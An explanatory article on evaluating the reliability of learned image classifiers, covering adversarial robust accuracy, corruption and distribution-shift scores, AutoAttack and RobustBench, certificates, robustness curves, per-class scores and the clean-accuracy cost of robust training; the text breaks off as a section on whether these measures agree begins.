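# Measuring the reliability of learned classifiers beyond single robustness scores

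## What is a robustness score, and what does reliability mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. For example, a mail filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and an image classifier names the object in a photograph. A learned classifier gets its sorting rules from examples that people have labelled, rather than having them written by a programmer. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, start from the observation that such models often reach high accuracy under training conditions and then fail in unexpected ways in use.

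A robustness score measures how much of its accuracy a classifier keeps under some kind of disturbance. Reliability is the broader notion of how dependably a classifier gives correct answers, or signals that it cannot, in the conditions where it is used.

### From an input to a probability

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. The last layer of the network puts out one score for each class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores can have any size and sign. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

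$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, with scores 4, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the answer is "cat", and the largest probability, 0.844, commonly serves as the confidence score. The probabilities for cat, dog and horse always sum to one, even if the photograph shows a teapot. They also depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −1, −3 and −4 produce the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, although every class now has a low score.

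Training sets the parameters. For each labelled example, the program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. With the scores above, the loss is 0.17 if the photograph shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a horse. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The aim is a low expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[L(\theta,x,y)]$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The expectation covers only pairs of input $x$ and label $y$ drawn from the distribution $D$, so inputs from other sources don't affect it.

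### What a test set estimates

A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back some labelled examples, the test set, and count errors there. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe this as an estimation problem with two quantities, the empirical error on the $n$ test examples and the expected error on the whole population behind them:

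$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \qquad\qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The first quantity is a sound estimate of the second if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. For example, an error of 5% on 10,000 images has a sampling uncertainty of about ±0.4 percentage points.

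The independence of model and test data is easily lost in practice. Popular test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and a developer who keeps whichever model has the lowest test error will underestimate its true error. Freiesleben and Zezulka are slightly less concerned about such reuse, which they say does not always invalidate the inference but can widen the margin of error considerably.

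For robustness, the important condition is that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test set. A test score describes performance on such inputs, known as in-distribution data. It doesn't guarantee the same performance with a new camera, in a different season, or against a user who wants the classifier to fail.

### Three robustness scores

The best-known robustness score grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were hardly visible to people. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added so much noise that the digits were hardly readable,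 and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation for the gap between the effects of adversarial and random changes. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average magnitude $m$, an attacker can raise it by $\epsilon m n$ by moving every pixel a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. No single pixel changes visibly, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels. The effects of random changes mostly cancel because some raise the score and others lower it.

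Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 only if the answer stays correct under every permitted alteration $\delta$. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the bars stand for a measure of distance. The most common measure, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel; another, $\ell_2$, is ordinary Euclidean distance. The kind and size of alteration together make up the threat model.

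This form follows *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which lets the attacker choose an alteration separately for each image. Some papers write the minimum outside the average, which taken literally describes a much weaker attacker who must use the same alteration on every image.

Nobody can try every $\delta$, so evaluators run an attack instead, typically projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back inside the budget if it has strayed. An attack can fail even when a successful alteration exists, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and RobustBench, a public ranking, exist to make such figures tighter and comparable. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained were 89%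 accurate on MNIST under their strongest attacks, but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The score assumes an opponent who tailors the damage to the classifier and to each image but stays within the budget.

Most damage to photographs has no opponent behind it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore proposed an average in place of a worst case. Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy when some process $c$, drawn from a set $C$ of common corruptions, has degraded the image:

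$$\mathrm{CR} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, and each has five levels of severity. The simplest summary is the mean of the 75 resulting accuracies.

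Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred a summary that allows for some corruptions being harder than others. For each type, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network. The average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet's mCE is therefore 100, and ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, has an mCE of 76.7. ResNet-50's results for individual corruptions range from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. A network can also lower its mCE by making fewer errors on all images, even if corruption causes just as many additional errors as before. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only those additional errors, the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet almost disappeared.

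*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which compares 326 image classifiers, handles the same difficulty by dividing each classifier's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. But this ratio can be higher for a classifier that makes more mistakes on both kinds of image. For example, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% on clean images to 60% on corrupted ones scores 0.67, while one that falls from 75% to 54% scores 0.72.

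Corruption scores assume that corruptions do not depend on the classifier, and that the listed ones represent those that will occur in a camera's images. In the formula, $C$ is supposed to approximate real-world frequencies, but the benchmark gives frost and JPEG compression equal weight, which is unlikely to be right for any particular camera.

The remaining score uses new images from a different source instead of damaged copies of old ones. It is plain accuracy under another distribution $D'$ with the same classes:

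$$\mathrm{SA} = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big(f(x) = y\big)$$

For ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues combine five such sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes a medical case in which the training and test retina scans come from different countries. Using these sets to judge reliability means assuming that the next change of source will resemble one already collected. Good results on sketches are weak evidence that a classifier will work on images from a hospital's new scanner. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that all their evaluation protocols are proxies that may not reflect true performance in the dimension they target.

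### What reliability asks for

Robustness and reliability have no settled definitions. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, reviewed several hundred papers and found the concept of robustness "ill-defined". Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found that international standards conflict, with one draft listing robustness as part of reliability and two other documents treating reliability as part of robustness. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as the relative stability of some target when something specified changes. Under this definition, a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies both the target and the change. All three scores above use accuracy as the target but involve different changes.

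Reliability, by contrast, is defined relative to a particular use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that is now under revision, takes its definition from engineering. An item is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For a classifier, this implies four separate requirements: it should make few errors in its intended use, its errors should not be concentrated in a hidden group of inputs, its confidence should fall when its answer is wrong, and it should respond sensibly to an input that belongs to none of its classes.

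Making few errors in the intended use means making few errors on the mix of inputs the classifier will actually receive, which engineers call the operational profile. If a share $q_g$ of the inputs belongs to group $g$ and the classifier errs on a fraction $e_g$ of that group, the overall error is $\sum_g q_g e_g$. A change in the shares can double this error even if every $e_g$ stays the same, so NIST wants every accuracy figure to come with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use. Making few errors in use also requires resistance to attacks and to corruptions such as fog, in proportion to how often each occurs.

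A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on some inputs. A classifier that is perfect on nine tenths of its inputs and wrong on 40% of the rest has an overall error rate of 4%. The people who send in the remaining tenth face the 40% error rate, and nobody will know unless someone measures that slice (a describable subset, such as night-time images) separately. Tran and colleagues give the mild example of a network trained on all kinds of dogs whose users photograph only terriers. NIST allows for results broken down by data segment but does not require them.

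The demand on confidence concerns what happens after an error. A wrong answer with low confidence can go to a person for checking, and a wrong answer with high confidence usually cannot, because it looks like all the right ones. Robustness does not bring this property with it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples and cut its error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, a large gain in robust accuracy. On the attacked digits that it still got wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%. (Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of correct answers, is a related and stricter requirement.)

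Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, divide reliability differently, into accuracy on in-distribution data, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to adversarial attack, calibration, and detection of inputs from outside the system's domain. They score each from 0 to 1 and average the five. The list is sensible, but the average can hide failures just as a single robustness score can, since a classifier that never detects out-of-domain inputs can make up for it by doing well on the other four.

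### Shifted inputs and unknown-class inputs

Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways that call for opposite responses. Tran and colleagues illustrate both with a classifier trained on photographs of dogs. A drawing of a dog is a shifted input, because its class was in the training data and only its appearance has changed. The classifier should still answer "dog". A photograph of a coyote is an unknown-class input. It may look much more like the training photographs than the drawing does, but none of the available labels is correct, so the classifier should flag the image or decline to classify it.

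Researchers often call both "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Tran and colleagues note that earlier work sometimes used "out-of-distribution detection" only for the coyote problem, whereas recent work applies "out-of-distribution" to any departure from the training source. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) even counts adversarial examples among the shifted inputs.

Papers disagree about whether a detector should flag shifted inputs as well as new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection methods, counts shifted inputs as ordinary because the classifier should be able to handle them, and reserves detection for new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of change as independent and considers detection useful for both. For example, a system that moves from day to night may meet only familiar classes,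 but its operators would still want a warning that its accuracy is likely to drop. Which view is right depends on how well the classifier handles the shift. Flagging every drawing of a dog is useful only if the classifier doesn't recognise drawings.

### Two classifiers with one score

In a hypothetical example, a recycling plant is choosing between two classifiers to sort items on a conveyor belt into glass, metal, paper and plastic. The supplier has tested both on 1,000 photographs taken in daylight. Without any attack, classifier A classifies 970 correctly and classifier B 960. Under attack with the same perturbation budget, each still classifies 600 correctly.

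Each day, 10,000 items of the four materials pass the camera in the plant, 9,000 in daylight and 1,000 under lamps at night. Fifty batteries also pass it each day. They belong to none of the four classes and can start a fire in the crusher. Any item with a confidence score below 0.8 goes to a human sorter.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (supplier's test) | 60% | 60% |
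| Accuracy without attack (supplier's test) | 97% | 96% |
| Error rate in the plant | 6% | 4% |
| Error rate at night | 33% | 4% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Batteries sent to the human sorter | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

On the supplier's figures, A is the better purchase because it is one point more accurate than B and has the same robustness score. In the plant, however, A makes 600 errors a day, compared with B's 400. More than half of A's errors occur at night, and few reach the human sorter because A assigns high confidence to most of them. A also lets 45 batteries through.

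Robust accuracy could not have revealed any of this. The supplier computed it from daylight photographs of the four materials, and it measures only whether the label stayed correct under attack, not the classifier's confidence. A corruption benchmark might have done slightly better if it included darkness, but it averages over fifteen corruption types, so a 30-point drop on one of them lowers the score by only two points. Accuracy on shifted inputs would have revealed the weakness at night if someone had thought to collect photographs at night. None of the three scores can account for the batteries, because each formula compares the classifier's answer with a correct label $y$, and the list has no correct label for a battery.

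## What does an adversarial robustness score leave out?

The two recycling classifiers had the same robust accuracy but behaved differently at night and with batteries. An attack test is not meant to detect such differences. Even for attacks, robust accuracy does not show how well a classifier performs under slightly larger alterations or other kinds of alteration, how hard a successful alteration is to find, which classes are weakest, or how much the protection reduced ordinary accuracy. Researchers have proposed a separate measure for each of these.

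### How AutoAttack and RobustBench produce the score

Before 2020, people proposing a new defence usually tested it with attacks they had chosen and tuned themselves. Most used projected gradient descent. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives two reasons why this attack can miss alterations that would fool the network. It takes steps of a fixed size, which may be wrong for that network. It also relies on the gradient of the usual loss to determine which way to move each pixel to raise the loss, and this gradient can vanish.

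The earlier scores of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse show how the gradient vanishes. Multiplying all three by 100 changes no answer, but softmax now gives "cat" a probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero, the attack stalls, and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make the attack much more effective. They therefore designed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio:

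$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score, and its denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. When the correct class scores highest, scores of 4, 2 and 1 give −0.67, and so do scores of 400, 200 and 100. The ratio is positive when the classifier's answer is wrong.

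AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break, and the user has nothing to tune. The first is a version of projected gradient descent that uses the usual loss and halves its step size whenever progress stalls. The second is the same method with a form of the new loss that targets particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration to the image that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the classifier's outputs, so a vanishing gradient does not affect it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

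Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turns this test into a public ranking with perturbation budgets fixed in advance. For CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255. Image files store each pixel's brightness in each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each number by up to eight. The $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. The ranking excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because such designs often obstruct the standard attacks without adding much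 robustness.

The rules can still admit classifiers whose robustness is overestimated. One eligible classifier had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell to 7.4%. They now flag any classifier on which Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack uses less information than those attacks and should not outperform them, so if it does, the gradients are probably misleading.

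### Upper and lower bounds

All three figures for that classifier are upper bounds on its true robust accuracy, since a better attack might still lower them.

A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the budget can change the answer for a given image. For example, suppose the score for "cat" is 2 higher than any other score, and an analysis of the network shows that no permitted alteration can reduce this lead by more than 1.5. The answer must then stay "cat". Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists, so

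$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

If a classifier still labels 600 of 1,000 images correctly under attack, and certificates prove that 450 of those are robust, its true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. The other 150 images have neither been broken by an attack nor proven robust. Determining exactly which of them are robust is computationally intractable in general, even for very small networks. RobustBench reports only the upper bound because, according to Croce and colleagues, certificates often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

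Both bounds depend on the quality of the tools used to compute them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and a test suite that exposed bugs in three established verification programs. Such bugs can make a supposed lower bound too high.

### The rest of the curve

For every image there is a smallest alteration that makes the classifier wrong. Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images for which this smallest alteration is larger than $\varepsilon$, so a single score is one point on a curve. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend reporting the whole curve, which they draw in terms of errors:

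$$R(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{P}\big(\exists\, x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \neq y\big) = 1 - \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)$$

Here $d$ is the chosen distance. Consider two hypothetical classifiers for ten classes:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy of C | Accuracy of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 95% | 85% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 30% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 10% | 30% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 10% |

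Classifier C scores 20 points higher than classifier D on a benchmark that allows perturbations of up to 4/255, but 20 points lower on one that allows up to 8/255. For half of the test images, a perturbation of 4/255 is too small to make C err, but one of 8/255 is enough. D makes more mistakes to begin with, but its accuracy falls more slowly as the perturbations grow.

The ranking of real classifiers can also change with the attack budget. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. One was trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Another was trained to keep its decision boundaries far from the training images under two distance measures at once. The adversarially trained network had higher robust accuracy at 4/255 (32% against 26%) but slightly lower at 8/255 (8% against 9%). A one-point lead is weak evidence, but a third network,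 trained to minimise a provable bound on its loss, provided a clearer reversal at smaller budgets. The adversarially trained network was ahead of it at 1/255, by 62% to 57%, and behind it at 4/255, by 32% to 43%.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, had already found such reversals among 16 defended and ordinary models. The ranking also changed with the number of attack steps. Yet of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues examined from three major conferences, 12 gave results for only one budget.

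Curves are harder to rank than single numbers, so several researchers have tried to condense them. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) proposed the accuracy-robustness area, which is the area between the classifier's curve and a horizontal line at the accuracy of guessing. If straight lines join the points in the table and one unit of budget is 1/255, the area is 5.3 for C and 5.9 for D. D therefore scores higher, even though it makes three times as many errors when nobody attacks. Woods and colleagues report a similar result on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network had 90.9% clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) and an area of 0.0124, while their own network had 68.4% clean accuracy and an area of 0.0197.

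McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, object that the area rewards accuracy too low to be of any use. A post office that loses money once its handwriting reader makes more than 5% errors gains nothing if the reader achieves 40% rather than 30% under a strong attack. Their measure counts the area only up to the budget at which accuracy first falls below a threshold $\tau$:

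$$\mathrm{EVP}(\tau) = \int_0^{D_\tau} \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon, \qquad D_\tau = \inf\{\varepsilon : \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) < \tau\}$$

C scores higher than D with a threshold of 70% (4.1 against 1.9) but lower with a threshold of 40% (5.4 against 6.0). McCoppin and colleagues found that the ranking of four CIFAR-10 networks also depended on the threshold. An ordinary network scored best at thresholds above about 95%, and a network trained against small alterations scored best between 85% and 95%. At lower thresholds, the best-scoring networks were those trained against progressively larger alterations.

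Expected viable performance requires choosing a threshold instead of a budget. This is an improvement when the threshold is based on the costs of a real application. For other cases, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default of 25% for ten classes and only 1.7% for 1,000, which few users would call viable. Both area measures also weight every budget in their range equally. That is reasonable if the attacker's budget is unknown, but an attacker who is free to choose will normally use the largest alteration that escapes notice.

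### How many alterations succeed

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if even one permitted alteration changes the classifier's answer. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the successful alterations around every image. Its robust accuracy would still be 0%, the same as with no defence.

Counting successful alterations directly is impractical, because random sampling almost never hits one. Olivier and Raj measure instead how much freedom an attacker needs. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the program starts with a random pattern $u$ that moves every pixel value up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, and puts the pixel values in a random order $\sigma$. The attacker may reverse the direction of only the first $m$ values in that order. Adversarial sparsity is the average of the smallest $m$ that lets the attacker succeed:

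$$\mathrm{AS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\sigma}\Big[\min\{m : \Delta^m_{u,\sigma} \cap \mathrm{Adv}(x) \neq \varnothing\}\Big]$$

$\mathrm{Adv}(x)$ is the set of successful alterations, and $\Delta^m_{u,\sigma}$ is the set of alterations available to the attacker. Each additional free value doubles the number available, so if successful alterations are scattered evenly, an increase of one in sparsity corresponds to roughly half as many of them. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker must stay within a certain angle of a random direction, and sparsity is the average angle needed to succeed. Because the attacker still searches for the worst available alteration, sparsity differs from the chance that random noise causes an error.

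Olivier and Raj estimated sparsity on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, using 100 random starting points for each image. An undefended network had a sparsity of 57 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 8/255, and every adversarially trained network had a sparsity above 200. But among the adversarially trained networks, higher robust accuracy often went with lower sparsity. One network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 47% and a sparsity of 277, while a much larger and more recent network had a robust accuracy of 66% and a sparsity of 202.

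This does not mean that the newer network is easier to attack, because Olivier and Raj calculate sparsity only on images for which an attack succeeds. If better training stops attacks from succeeding on images that had few successful alterations, those images drop out of the calculation and average sparsity falls. A fair comparison of two robust networks would require the same images for both.

The measure is more informative for networks with a robust accuracy of zero. JPEG compression of the input, a defence that stronger attacks had defeated, raised sparsity from 57 to 81. Smoothing the image raised it to 78, and smoothing combined with reducing the number of colours raised it to 87. Reducing the colours alone raised it only to 60. These defences therefore seem to block some $\ell_\infty$ alterations, but none of them raised sparsity for $\ell_2$ attacks. Compression and smoothing also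 reduced clean accuracy from 88% to 77% and 74%, respectively.

Some ordinary training techniques also helped. RICAP, which patches together pieces of several training images, raised sparsity to 105 without adversarial training or loss of clean accuracy. Robust accuracy stayed at zero, so it did not reflect these improvements.

Higher sparsity gives little protection against a patient attacker with full access to the network, who needs only one successful alteration. Sparsity could matter when the attacker cannot control every pixel. Olivier and Raj think accuracy should probably remain the main measure for ranking strong defences, with sparsity as a research tool.

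### Other kinds of attack

Robust accuracy for $\ell_\infty$ alterations doesn't measure how well a classifier withstands an attacker who tints the image or bends its outlines. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Three types use ordinary distance limits. The others change colours, shift pixels slightly, stretch the image elastically, alter its JPEG-compressed form in two ways, or use a distance that approximates human perception.

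Some of these attacks are harder to resist than others. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each classifier with a specialist, a modest network trained against exactly the attack $P$ in question:

$$\mathrm{CR}(f, P) = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ under } P}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under } P}$$

They call this the competitiveness ratio, and report both its average and its minimum over the 180 attacks. The best average was 67.8, and the classifier with the second-best average had trained only against $\ell_2$ alterations, so existing defences carry over to unfamiliar attacks to some extent. The best minimum was 3.3. Since a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the classifier with that minimum was right at most 3.3% of the time under its worst attack, while random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

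Classifiers did worst against attacks that move pixels around, and none averaged more than 38.5 against elastic stretching. Choices that improve a single score did not always help. In one series of experiments, larger networks did worse than smaller ones on several attacks at once, and longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the minimum, mainly because of the elastic attacks.

Croce and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, partly for testing defences against threat models for which they had not trained. Tests like this are open to the same objection, and they are unfair if the aim is to learn whether a training method achieves its purpose. Someone about to use the classifier has a different concern, because the attacker will not keep to the threat model from training. Even so, the minimum depends heavily on which attacks and strengths are listed, and one extreme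 entry can determine it.

### Weak classes

Robust accuracy is also an average over classes. Earlier research that Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, review found gaps of more than 30 percentage points between the robust accuracies of different classes in the same network. Their own method makes such gaps visible without running attacks. It builds on an existing measure, the GREAT Score, which gives each image the value

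$$g(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}} \cdot \max\Big\{p_y - \max_{j \neq y} p_j,\; 0\Big\}$$

where $p_y$ is the output for the correct class after scaling to between 0 and 1. The value is zero for a wrong answer and grows with the lead of the correct class. The GREAT Score averages $g$ over all images, and the GF-Score averages it separately for each class, then reports the lowest class score, the range from lowest to highest, and measures of inequality borrowed from economics.

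Shah and colleagues scored each class separately in 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of them and "dog" in the other four. In the network with the highest robust accuracy, the overall score was 0.47, but "automobile" scored 0.62 and "cat" only 0.28. Because the networks were trained differently, the pattern probably reflects the images, in which cats and dogs look alike. Two of five ImageNet networks had a class whose score rounded to 0.000. With so many classes and only 50 validation images for each, the lowest class score will be low partly by chance.

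They also conclude that scores are less equal across classes in more robust networks, but this depends on how one measures inequality. The difference between the best and worst class scores was 0.11 in one of the lowest-scoring networks and 0.43 in one of the highest-scoring. But the best class scored 3.4 times as high as the worst in the first network and 3.0 times as high in the second. Their own relative measure, a form of the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes, also mostly falls as the overall score rises. Croce and colleagues found the same for robust accuracy on RobustBench, where the spread between classes, relative to the average, shrinks as networks become more robust.

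Shah and colleagues describe $g(x)$ as a certified lower bound on the alteration needed to change the answer. This is doubtful for the classifier itself, because dividing all the logits by a small constant changes no answers but pushes the probability of each chosen class towards 1. Every correctly classified image would then receive nearly the maximum value of 1.25, however fragile the network is. The robustness scores for each class are better read as average leads in confidence, and ordinary robust accuracy, broken down by class, is a safer guide to which classes an attacker can exploit.

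### The cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy next to its robust accuracy, but it does not show the clean accuracy an ordinary network would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 RobustBench models in four tracks (combinations of dataset and budget). The gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of an ordinary reference model, so a negative gap means the robust model is less accurate on clean inputs.

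The choice of reference makes a large difference. Bunzel uses the best result, the median result and the median of the top ten on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. He calculates each of these with and without models that used extra training data. He also uses the best result available by the year the robust model appeared, and an ordinary model with the same architecture (the arrangement and size of its layers), or a related one if no figure exists for the same architecture. The table gives average clean and robust accuracy in percent and average gaps in percentage points.

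| Track | Models | Clean | Robust | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
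| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The gap to the best model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best model usually has a more powerful architecture. Comparing models with the same architecture comes closer to isolating that loss. Bunzel found a match for 184 models, but 94 of these matches are proxies with a related architecture. The proxies make little difference for CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has none. For CIFAR-100, only ten matches are exact, and using only those reduces the average gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points. Even exact matches may differ in training data or procedure.

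A loss of accuracy is typical but not inevitable. In the most favorable architecture-matched comparisons, accuracy rose slightly, by 0.40 points in the CIFAR-10 $\ell_2$ track and 0.39 points on ImageNet. The most robust model in the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ track had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%, both far above the track's averages.

Whether a robust network is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share $a$ of inputs comes from attackers who use the full perturbation budget, and an ordinary network gets all of these wrong. On the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ averages, the robust network is 53.4 points more accurate on the attacked inputs and 7.6 points less accurate on the rest. It makes fewer errors overall only if $53.4a > 7.6(1-a)$, that is, if attacks make up more than about 12% of inputs. The threshold is lower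 if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it would at a border checkpoint.

### The case for a single standard score

Despite these omissions, the standard score remains a reasonable choice for its original purpose. Before it was adopted, the people who proposed a defence also chose the attack, its settings and often the budget. Risse and colleagues point out that a free choice of budget can make either of two classifiers look much better. Fixing the budget in advance removes that freedom, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. The common test also exposed the 13 overstated defences, which a richer set of measures based on weak attacks would have missed. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

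A worst-case measure also suits cases with a real opponent. Someone who wants a forbidden image to pass a filter can try many alterations and needs only one to work, so an average over alterations would be falsely reassuring. The budget weakens this argument, because a real attacker doesn't have to stay within eight levels of brightness and may be able to crop the image or paste something over part of it. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small alterations is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in use.

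Much of the missing information would take little extra computation to add. Robust accuracy by class and the gap to an ordinary model require no further attacks, and Dong and colleagues note that an attack that searches for the smallest successful alteration provides the whole curve at once. Testing many kinds of attack takes much more computation. Dai and colleagues had to run 180 attacks on every classifier, which limited their benchmark to the small images of CIFAR-10.

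## Do different measures of robustness and reliability agree?

An attack test could still be a useful shortcut if classifiers that resist attacks also classify foggy images and sketches accurately and report lower confidence when they are likely to be wrong. Developers could then run that one test and infer the other scores. If all the scores reflected one underlying quality, they would be correlated across classifiers.

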